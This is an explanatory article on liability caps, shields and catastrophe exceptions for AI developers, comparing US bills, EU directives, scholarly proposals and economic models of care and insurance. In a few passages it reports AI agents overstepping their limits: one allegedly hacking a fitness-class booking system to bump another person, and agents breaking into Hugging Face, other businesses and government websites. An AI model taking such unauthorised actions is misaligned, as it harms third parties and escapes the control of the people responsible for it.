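# Liability caps for AI and their exceptions for catastrophic and environmental harm

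## What a liability cap does, and what AI developers owe without one

A liability cap is a legal limit on how much a company must pay for harm it causes. Legislatures have set such caps for nuclear plants, ships and aircraft, often because they feared that a single accident could bankrupt any company in the industry. Neither US federal law nor EU law has a cap specifically for AI. Lawmakers are now considering proposals to limit AI liability, and the hardest disagreement is over whether a limit should still apply when an AI system contributes to hundreds of deaths or poisons a river basin.

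A liability cap has no effect unless a victim has a winning claim, so how much it saves developers and costs victims depends on how easily victims can win.

### Who sues whom

Civil liability law lets people who suffer harm claim money from whoever is responsible for it. The person who sues is the claimant (in American courts, the plaintiff), the party being sued is the defendant, and the money is called damages.

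A minor incident in Australia, which Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) recounts, shows how many parties an AI case can involve. A man asked his AI agent, a program that acts on websites and accounts on his behalf, to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. That person and the owner of the booking system might look to the user, who gave the instruction. They might look to the operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, or to the developer, meaning the company that trained and released the model underneath it. The cloud provider that hosts the model is a further candidate. (One company often fills several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.)

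Under negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant's carefulness is no defence, although most strict liability rules require something else, such as a defect in a product. Both require causation, which means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that the connection between them is not too remote. A crime committed by someone else between the conduct and the harm can break that connection.

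Nobody can fully explain why a large AI model produced a given output, which makes fault and causation harder to prove. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a claim can still succeed. If an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, she said, a court may infer fault from that fact alone, without examining the software.

### Caps, shields and limited liability

After finding the defendant liable and valuing the harm, a court applies the cap by reducing any award above the legal maximum to that maximum, which may apply per event, per claimant or to the company's total liability. The statute must also specify which harms count towards the maximum and whether misconduct such as recklessness removes it (a conduct exception). It may require the company to hold insurance or reserved funds so that it can pay the capped amount. It may also name someone to pay for losses above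 the cap; otherwise, the victims bear them.

A liability shield goes further than a cap because a company that meets stated conditions owes nothing. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes this approach as a "carrot" that gives developers immunity in exchange for measures such as third-party audits and transparency disclosures. The "stick" is ordinary liability, and the "net" is a compensation scheme that pays victims without requiring proof of fault.

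Limited liability in company law differs from a liability cap. It protects shareholders, who with rare exceptions can lose only what they invested, while the company itself still owes the full amount. But claimants can't collect more than the company's assets and insurance cover, so every company has a practical ceiling on what it pays, even where the law sets none. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists this problem, known as being judgment-proof, first among the distortions that weaken a firm's incentive to take care.

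Suppose an AI accident does $50 billion of harm and the developer can raise $10 billion from everything it owns and insures. With no cap, victims recover 20 cents on the dollar and the company fails. With a $1 billion cap, they recover 2 cents on the dollar and the company keeps $9 billion. With a liability shield, they recover nothing. Lifting the cap for catastrophes would therefore raise victims' recovery from 2 cents on the dollar to 20, leaving 80% of the harm uncompensated.

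### Three designs

A general cap limits liability for harm of any size. For example, the EU's first product liability law, *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1985), let each member state cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The cap could not be lower than 70 million ECU (the unit that the euro later replaced at one to one).

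A general cap with a harm exception limits liability for ordinary accidents but not for catastrophes. For example, a statute might cap a developer's liability at $1 billion per event but remove the cap if the event kills more than 100 people.

The reverse design is a cap or shield that applies only to catastrophes. Under such a rule, a developer that publishes a safety plan might owe nothing for an event that kills more than 100 people but owe full damages for a smaller one.

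The harm exception and the catastrophe-only shield both define a catastrophe by a threshold and give it a separate rule, but their effects are opposite. If one accident kills 90 people, below the threshold, and another kills 110, above it, the developer faces unlimited claims for the second accident under the exception and no claims for it under the shield.

A generous general cap with no harm exception is also close in practice to the catastrophe-only design, because it mostly limits liability for large disasters. The 70 million ECU minimum would almost never reduce a claim by one injured person, but it would matter if one defect injured a great many people. If a defect killed 1,000 people and courts valued each death at 1 million ECU, a cap at that minimum would leave 70,000 ECU for each family. The developer would still have to pay up to the limit, which it would not have to do under a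 shield.

### The United States: uncapped, but hard to win

American claims against AI companies rest mainly on general tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which is mostly state law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. She also reports that few precedents settle who pays for the acts of a rogue AI agent, or how careful a developer has to be.

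Claims would most likely rest on negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a developer was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the norms for reasonable practice are still forming. A developer that did everything its peers do and still caused a disaster might owe nothing. Calo does think negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

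A second basis is product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn of a danger. This liability is nominally strict, but for design defects, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which comes close to a negligence test. For AI, there is first a dispute over whether a chatbot is a product at all. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida let product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) treats design liability as the most immediate risk that the 2025 rulings created for AI companies. But the Florida court only declined to dismiss the claims early and did not find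 the company liable.

OpenAI is contesting the same point in suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026, it argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for criminal use of factual information, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). The survivors and families amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Meanwhile, plaintiffs' lawyers are hedging by pleading both product liability and negligence, as in three San Francisco suits over a 15-year-old's suicide and two cases of alleged AI-induced psychosis (IT-Online, 2026, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*).

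The Florida argument about other people's crimes matters for catastrophes because many of the feared scenarios involve a person misusing a model. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would settle the argument in developers' favour. It recommends that states not hold developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). This would protect developers only from liability for that kind of misuse, but it would apply however large the harm.

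One American doctrine could make developers strictly liable even without a defect. Courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and the standard example is blasting with explosives. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, gives two conditions: the activity creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it is not in common usage. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued that training and deploying the most advanced models should qualify, because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. Calo's doubt and the wide use of chatbots both weigh against this view. The outcome probably depends heavily on how a court describes the activity, since many people use AI but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Unless a court adopts Weil's view, it would be unwise to assume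 that victims of an AI catastrophe could recover without proving fault.

### The European Union: strict, uncapped and narrow

The EU imposes strict liability for defective products and has now extended it to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. (Some summaries say "after 9 December", but a correction of May 2026 settled the date.) Member states must write the rules into national law, and progress is uneven. Germany published its new Act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), while Spain was at an early stage that month, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

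The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud. A developer whose model is part of an operator's product can be liable as the maker of a component. If both companies are liable, the victim may claim full compensation from either.

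The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts can order the defendant to hand over evidence, and they presume a defect if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. Manufacturers of defective products are no less liable when a hacker contributed to the harm.

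Member states can no longer set a national cap. Article 15 bars national law from limiting or excluding liability to the injured person, and the preamble gives "financial ceilings" as an example of a prohibited limit. The table matching old articles to new ones lists no successor to the article on the 70 million ECU cap. No national parliament could adopt any of the three designs for claims under the directive unless the EU first amended its own law.

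The 1985 rules govern products placed on the market before the changeover, so the cap still applies to those products in states that chose to adopt it. It limits only strict liability under the directive. The 1985 text left other claims untouched, so a producer might owe more if a victim could prove negligence.

The directive's uncapped liability covers only a limited set of harms, however. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for business, and loss of non-professional data. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or harm to nature that nobody owns, for which the EU has separate rules. Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, would have no claim of its own under the directive because it is a business.

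The "development risk" defence could matter more than any cap. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. Member states may remove this defence for particular categories of product. An unprecedented failure in a new AI model seems to be the kind of case the defence was made for. But courts will have to reconcile it with the preamble, where the European Parliament and Council wrote that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

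Harms outside the directive fall under national law, which often requires fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, with one Green member asking for an act that also covers testing and development. The centre-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, is enough. Italy has acted on its own. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the defendant's liability insurer.

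### Caps in the terms of service

Developers can also cap their liability by contract. Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer paid over some recent period. Such a clause binds only customers who agreed to it. The person bumped from the Australian fitness class had not agreed to any terms with the agent's developer, and the patients of a hospital shut down by an AI-assisted cyberattack would not have either. Most victims of a catastrophe are likely to have no contract with the developer, and only legislation can limit their claims in advance.

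The clause is not always enforceable, even against customers. American courts usually enforce it between businesses, but less readily where someone has suffered bodily injury or the supplier was grossly negligent. In the EU, Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive also overrides contract terms, so a consumer injured by a defective AI system can claim full compensation whatever the terms of service say. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive does not cover these losses because it applies to harm to people, not lost money.

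A developer's contract with an operator may also require the operator to reimburse any damages the developer pays to outsiders. The injured person can still sue the developer for the full amount, and the developer bears the cost if the operator is insolvent.

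## What has been proposed for AI

A few proposals would limit claims by people who have no contract with the developer, which terms of service cannot do. The European Parliament asked for a general liability cap in 2020. In the United States, a federal bill would shield developers of tools for professionals from liability, and an Illinois bill would shield developers only from liability for catastrophes. None of these has become law, and most proposals from 2026 would make it easier to sue developers.

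### The European Parliament's general cap

The European Parliament cannot introduce legislation itself, but it can ask the European Commission to do so. It asked for legislation on AI liability in October 2020, in resolution 2020/2014(INL), which passed by 626 votes to 25 and came with a complete draft regulation.

The draft made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. "Operator" covered both the company that puts a system to use and any company that keeps defining the system's features and supplying data or support, so a developer that hosts its own model could qualify. In return, the draft capped compensation at €2 million for death and bodily injury, and at €1 million for property damage and for serious non-physical harm that led to economic loss.

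These limits applied to the combined claims of everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system, not to each victim separately. If the claims exceeded the cap, each would be reduced in proportion. The family of one person killed could receive up to €2 million, while the families of 100 people killed together would receive about €20,000 each. The draft set a general cap, with neither a harm exception nor a conduct exception.

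The cap limited only the new strict liability. Victims kept any claims they had under other laws, including product liability and environmental law. However, if one company both made and ran the system, the capped regime took priority over product liability.

The Commission did not take up the caps. Its proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have kept fault as the basis of liability and mostly helped claimants with evidence and proof. The EU could still adopt a cap for claims outside the Product Liability Directive, such as claims by businesses, but the members of Parliament who called for new rules in October 2026 want developers to bear more liability.

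### A shield for professional tools

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It covers AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers, financial advisers and other "learned professionals" use in serving clients. If a tool made an error, the client could still sue the professional but not the developer.

To earn this protection, the developer must publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model and where the model tends to fail. It must also publish the specification for how the model should behave, and keep both up to date. A developer loses the protection if it acts recklessly or commits wilful misconduct. Lummis argues that professionals can judge when to rely on a tool if its maker is open about its limits.

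The RISE Act has no threshold of harm, so within its field it works like a general liability cap of zero. Most errors in that field harm one client at a time, but an engineer's error can kill hundreds of people. If a dam failed because of a faulty AI calculation, the bill would not restore the developer's liability. The engineering firm would face the claims, probably with much less money than the developer has.

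The bill went to committee. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the day Lummis leaves the Senate.

### Illinois and the catastrophe-only shield

State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed Illinois Senate Bill 3444 in February 2026. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield developers of "frontier models" from liability for "critical harms" only. Frontier models are those that took more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing to train.

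A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. A hacker's use of a model to shut down hospitals meets neither condition, so the developer would face ordinary claims for the resulting deaths. The shield could apply if an AI agent launched the same attack on its own.

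To qualify for the bill's liability shield, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety and security protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a transparency report with a summary of its test results. The protocol has to explain how the developer tests for critical harms, what risk thresholds it uses and how it will monitor a model it deploys itself. But the bill sets no minimum standard for any of this, and developers may redact trade secrets. It also requires developers to follow the protocol only until release, so a developer that promised to monitor its model and then stopped could apparently keep the shield, unless a court found that reckless.

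A developer can skip the two publications if it does not reasonably foresee that a new model differs materially from one it has already evaluated. If it has a similar protocol, it can also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose AI or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. A developer that complies with another state's similar framework also qualifies.

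Since most American claims would rest on negligence, SB 3444 would remove the claim that victims of a catastrophe are most likely to have. Suppose a developer carelessly misreads its test results and releases a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen. Under current law, the victims' families would already struggle to hold the developer responsible for someone else's crime. Under the bill, they would have no claim against the developer unless they could prove recklessness, which is roughly the conscious disregard of a serious risk. They could still sue an operator that had not trained a frontier model itself, because the bill protects only developers, but it does not require anyone to hold insurance or to pay in the developer's place.

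The shield might also not cover injuries outside the state. American courts often apply the law of the place where the injury happened, so an Illinois statute would probably give little protection to a developer sued over deaths in Ohio.

### OpenAI's support and its retreat

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill in spring 2026. According to the trade news site PPC Land, which summarised reporting by Wired and Politico, she warned against inconsistent state rules and said state laws can work if they lead towards a federal system. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Until then, OpenAI had mostly fought bills that would have increased its liability.

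In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the "liability safe harbor" in SB 3444. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, which published the testimony, quotes her explanation that the company had been silent on that provision and that some people took its silence for endorsement. Her account is hard to reconcile with the bill, which requires publication of a safety protocol only as a condition of the safe harbor. Without that provision, the bill would contain almost nothing to support. Its sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI".

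Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. Its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", as Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports. Anat Lior and Gabriel Weil criticised the exchange at its centre. Lior said that for highly dangerous activities the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, whereas this bill would make victims prove intent or recklessness, which is very hard where AI is involved. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would give so little for nearly total protection. (He has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability.)

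Opponents also cited a poll in which 90% of Illinois respondents were against exempting AI companies from liability. Opposition to the bill's actual shield might be lower, because the Secure AI Project, a group that opposed the bill, commissioned the question, and the phrase "exempt from liability" leaves out the shield's conditions. PPC Land quotes Cunningham as saying that sweeping liability relief was "highly unlikely" to be in the final version.

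The Illinois Senate has not voted on SB3444. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the bill went back to the Assignments committee on 22 May after missing a deadline, and BillTrack50 (2026) showed no further action as of July. The bill will die in January 2027, when the current General Assembly ends, unless legislators revive it first.

Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed and Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). It requires the largest developers to adopt and follow a safety framework and, from 2028, to submit to outside audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the attorney general can enforce it, as with similar laws in California and New York, so victims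 gain no new right to sue. California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made large developers liable for critical harms, but the sponsor dropped liability from the version that became law, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

### Strict liability for catastrophes, with no cap

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a template for state legislators called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. Like SB 3444, it singles out events with 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. But it treats them in nearly the opposite way, making the developer strictly liable with no cap on damages.

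The ARCH Act would classify training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, settling by statute the question that Weil's argument leaves to the courts. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and the developer could not use the model's autonomous or unexpected behavior as a defense. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them. A developer that releases its model's weights (the files that let anyone run and modify the model) would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified versions.

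The definition of catastrophic harm includes substantial injury or illness to 500 people and significant disruption of critical infrastructure, and it adds up deaths and injuries over 12 months across all of a developer's models. If courts found that one company's chatbots had caused 100 suicides in a year, the deaths would count as catastrophic harm, and each family could sue without proving fault. If they had caused 60, the families would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, which the ARCH Act leaves in place.

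The only cap in the ARCH Act is on civil penalties, which a developer pays to the state and not to victims. The attorney general can seek up to $5 million per violation, but this limit does not apply if the violation involves significant disruption of critical infrastructure. This makes it a general cap with a harm exception, though the exception does not depend on the number of victims. A long power cut that killed nobody could lift the cap, while a pandemic that killed a million people might not unless it also disrupted infrastructure. The act does not define "violation", so a court could count each death separately and impose very large penalties even under the cap.

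*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary of the case for the ARCH Act, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence. This is a good argument for dropping the fault requirement. The summary also claims that the rule for AI would match the rule for every other ultra-hazardous activity. That is overstated, because US law caps liability for nuclear accidents.

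The larger gap is that the ARCH Act does not require developers to hold insurance or reserves, even though the institute warns of failures so large that no victim, deployer or insurer could absorb the losses. Victims of the worst events might therefore win their claims against a company that cannot pay.

A companion template from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, for harm of any size.

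### A capped but strict regime

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a regime between the ARCH Act and a liability shield. It applies the structure of nuclear liability law to Critical AI Occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have done so. The developer of the frontier model would be liable without proof of fault, but only up to a limit. Liability would also be channelled exclusively to the developer, so victims could not sue the operator or the cloud provider. The ARCH Act stops short of channelling because victims could still bring negligence claims against an operator.

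The developer would have to insure its capped liability so that money is available to pay victims. For losses too large for any insurer, Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes compulsory state insurance, with fees that rise with a developer's estimated risk.

Trout's regime, like SB 3444, limits liability only for a special class of very dangerous events. Victims could fare much better under Trout's regime because even a careful developer pays up to the cap, whereas under SB 3444 a careless developer owes nothing for a catastrophe if it has completed the required paperwork. Whether victims would be better off than they are now depends on the size of the cap and their chances of proving negligence under current law. A nearly hopeless claim for $50 billion may be worth less than a guaranteed share of $5 billion. The two papers are scholarly proposals,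 and Congress has not enacted either.

### Congress: easier claims, and the question of state law

McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that after AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies broke into businesses and interfered with government websites in 2026, an "unlikely coalition" began to argue for holding developers legally responsible. Several proposals in Congress would do this by making it easier to claim damages.

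The most developed proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and state and federal attorneys general sue developers under federal law. Its supporters include the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' organisation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. The bill has no cap, and it would void terms of service that unreasonably limit the developer's liability. It also addresses insolvency in a small way by letting an operator ask the court to dismiss a victim's suit if the developer is solvent and available to be sued, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. PolicyRisk's *S2937* lists two more co-sponsors from March 2026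 but no votes. Durbin, too, leaves the Senate in January 2027.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included similar rules in the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft she released in March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), the draft would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. These claims would cover financial and reputational harm as well as injury and property damage, a wider range than the EU directive covers. Victims would not have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the law firm wrote about it later that month.

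Two more efforts date from the autumn. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act on 7 October that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This could help bystanders in a catastrophe. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models.

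New Jersey's bill A5607 would make chatbot providers liable for any injury to a user, however careful the provider had been. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that an Assembly committee approved the bill on 19 October and sent it to the Appropriations Committee. The strict liability described in the article protects users, so a bystander who never used the chatbot would need another basis for a claim.

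Other federal bills deal mainly with safety rules but could affect damages, because they would override some of the state law on which most claims rest. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released as a draft in June, would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that it would preserve generally applicable state laws. Ordinary negligence law should therefore survive, but the draft might suspend the ARCH Act in a state that had enacted it, because the ARCH Act attaches liability specifically to developing frontier models.

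A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft's effect on victims would depend largely on whether they could sue for a breach of that duty or only a federal agency could enforce it.

Anthropic has circulated a bill that would let the government ask a judge to block a model if there is an imminent danger that it will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. On that description, it would leave tort law alone.

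### The Trump administration's position

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged the House Financial Services Committee in September 2026 not to give AI companies a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* only partly supports that claim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations while the industry works on voluntary standards. His request appears to concern competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree with each other, and would not affect the claims of accident victims. OpenAI had backed the Illinois bill but had disavowed the liability shield by September.

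Other officials have pointed to existing law. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, cited product liability law in October as part of the framework for holding developers accountable, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force had warned developers on 9 October to disclose incidents at once and "remedy any and all harm", as Eastland reported. These statements are in tension with the White House's recommendation in March to protect developers from liability for other people's crimes. That recommendation would do more than most of the bills in Congress to protect a developer whose model helped a terrorist.

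The task force changed its approach to incidents at a White House meeting on 12 November, where officials advised federal agencies to limit "regulatory liability" for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that companies would have less reason to hide them. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this to an unnamed official. The advice covers agency actions against companies, such as fines and enforcement orders. It does not reduce what a developer owes to the people it harms, because agencies cannot waive private claims under state law.

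### The proposals compared

None of these proposals caps damages and then lifts the cap for catastrophes. The closest is the ARCH Act, which does so for penalties.

| Proposal | Design | Who is covered | What they would owe, and on what conditions | Main supporters | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament resolution (2020) | General cap | Operators of high-risk AI systems | Strict liability up to €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property and some economic harm, shared among all victims | A large majority of the Parliament | The Commission did not adopt the caps |
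| RISE Act (2025) | General shield within one field | Developers of AI tools for professionals | Nothing, if they publish and update documentation and are not reckless | Senator Lummis | In committee; lapses in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Catastrophe-only shield | Frontier developers | Nothing for critical harms, if they publish reports and do not act intentionally or recklessly | Senator Cunningham; OpenAI, which later disavowed the shield | Back in the Assignments committee since May 2026 |
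| Trout's proposal (2024) | Catastrophe-only cap | Frontier developers | Strict and exclusive liability up to a limit, with compulsory insurance | Trout | Scholarly proposal |
| ARCH Act (2026) | No cap on damages; cap with a harm exception for penalties | Frontier developers | Strict liability for all catastrophic harm; penalties of up to $5 million per violation, unlimited for critical infrastructure | Future of Life Institute | Template for state legislatures |
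| AI LEAD Act (2025) | No cap | Developers, and operators that substantially modify or misuse a system | Full damages under federal product liability rules | Senators Durbin, Hawley, Welch and King | No recorded vote by August 2026; lapses in January 2027 |
| Trump America AI Act (2026) | No cap | Developers, and operators that substantially modify or misuse a system | Full damages for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty | Senator Blackburn | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
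| CLAIM Act (2026) | Makes claims easier | Developers | Damages to third parties | Representative Trahan | Draft, October 2026 |
| New Jersey A5607 (2026) | No cap | Chatbot providers | Strict liability for injuries to users | Consumer groups behind the model bill it draws on | Assembly Appropriations Committee |

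## The economic case for and against capping the largest harms

Proposals for AI range from no developer liability for a catastrophe to unlimited liability. Victims would prefer unlimited liability, but whether it would make a catastrophe less likely depends on how much a developer has to lose and what it can do to prevent one.

### The standard model

Economists usually assume that a firm chooses the level of care that minimises its expected cost:

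x + p(x) × min(h, y, L)

Here x is what the firm spends on care each year, and p(x) is the probability of an accident that year, which falls as spending rises. The harm from an accident is h, the firm's assets are y and the liability cap is L. After an accident, the firm pays the smallest of h, y and L.

Society bears all the harm, so its expected cost is x + p(x) × h. If y or L is smaller than h, the firm leaves part of the harm out of its calculation.

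Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, found that when firms' assets limit what they can pay in damages, they take too little care and take up activities they should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spends too little on its safety. J. S. Summers had analysed part of the problem in 1983. The formula above adds a liability cap to the one in Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*.

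L can be a general cap or one that applies only to catastrophes, since either would limit what a developer owes for a very large accident. An exception for catastrophic harm removes L from the formula, and a liability shield sets L to zero.

### A precaution worth buying

Suppose an AI accident would do $100 billion of harm. The developer can lower the yearly probability of the accident from 0.2% to 0.1% by spending $60 million a year on testing and security. Society's expected gain is 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million a year, so the precaution is worth its cost. The developer's expected gain is only 0.1% of what it would itself lose in the accident.

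| Situation | Amount at stake in an accident | Yearly gain from the precaution | Worth $60 million? | Yearly benefit needed to justify running the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $100 billion | $100 million | Yes | $160 million |
| Developer with a $5 billion cap | $5 billion | $5 million | No | $10 million |
| Developer with no cap and $20 billion in assets | $20 billion | $20 million | No | $40 million |
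| Developer with no cap and $80 billion in assets | $80 billion | $80 million | Yes | $140 million |
| Developer with a $70 billion cap, fully insured at a price that reflects its care | $70 billion, paid by the insurer | $70 million | Yes | $130 million |
| Developer with a $70 billion cap, fully insured at a flat price | $70 billion, paid by the insurer | Nothing | No | $140 million |

The last column gives the yearly total of the cost of care, expected payments to victims and insurance premiums. The system is worth running for society only if its benefits are at least $160 million a year, which covers $60 million for the precaution and $100 million for the remaining risk. A developer with a $5 billion cap would run it for a benefit of $10 million a year.

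The precaution is worth its cost of $60 million a year only to a developer that stands to lose at least $60 billion. Lifting the $5 billion cap would therefore persuade a developer with $80 billion to buy it, but not one with $20 billion. The poorer developer would become somewhat more careful, because it would be willing to pay up to $20 million a year for the same reduction in risk, instead of $5 million. The law would have to require financial security to get it to spend $60 million. Lifting the cap would not change the behaviour of a developer with less than $5 billion.

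Lifting a cap thus most affects developers that belong to large, profitable technology companies. A start-up with a high valuation may still be unable to pay, since a disaster could destroy the expected profits behind that valuation. Even a rich company can limit how much it could lose, for example by placing risky work in a subsidiary with few assets.

### Why the insurance has to be compulsory

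In the insured case, the fair premium is 0.2% of $70 billion, or $140 million a year. The precaution halves the premium, so even a developer with only $20 billion in assets saves $70 million a year in premiums by taking it.

That developer would not buy the policy voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover losses above $20 billion, which the developer would otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Insurance also depends on liability, because an insurer pays only what the developer owes. If liability were capped at $5 billion, a $70 billion policy would pay at most $5 billion. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, warned that insurance without liability would probably not make companies bear the costs they cause.

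The insurer must also be able to see how careful the developer is. If it cannot, the premium stays at $140 million whatever the developer does, and compulsory insurance removes the weak financial incentive the developer had to take the precaution. Shavell notes that insurers can check for safety equipment more easily than they can judge how a firm behaves. An AI insurer could probably confirm that a developer had secured its servers, but it might struggle to tell whether the developer had tested a model well enough.

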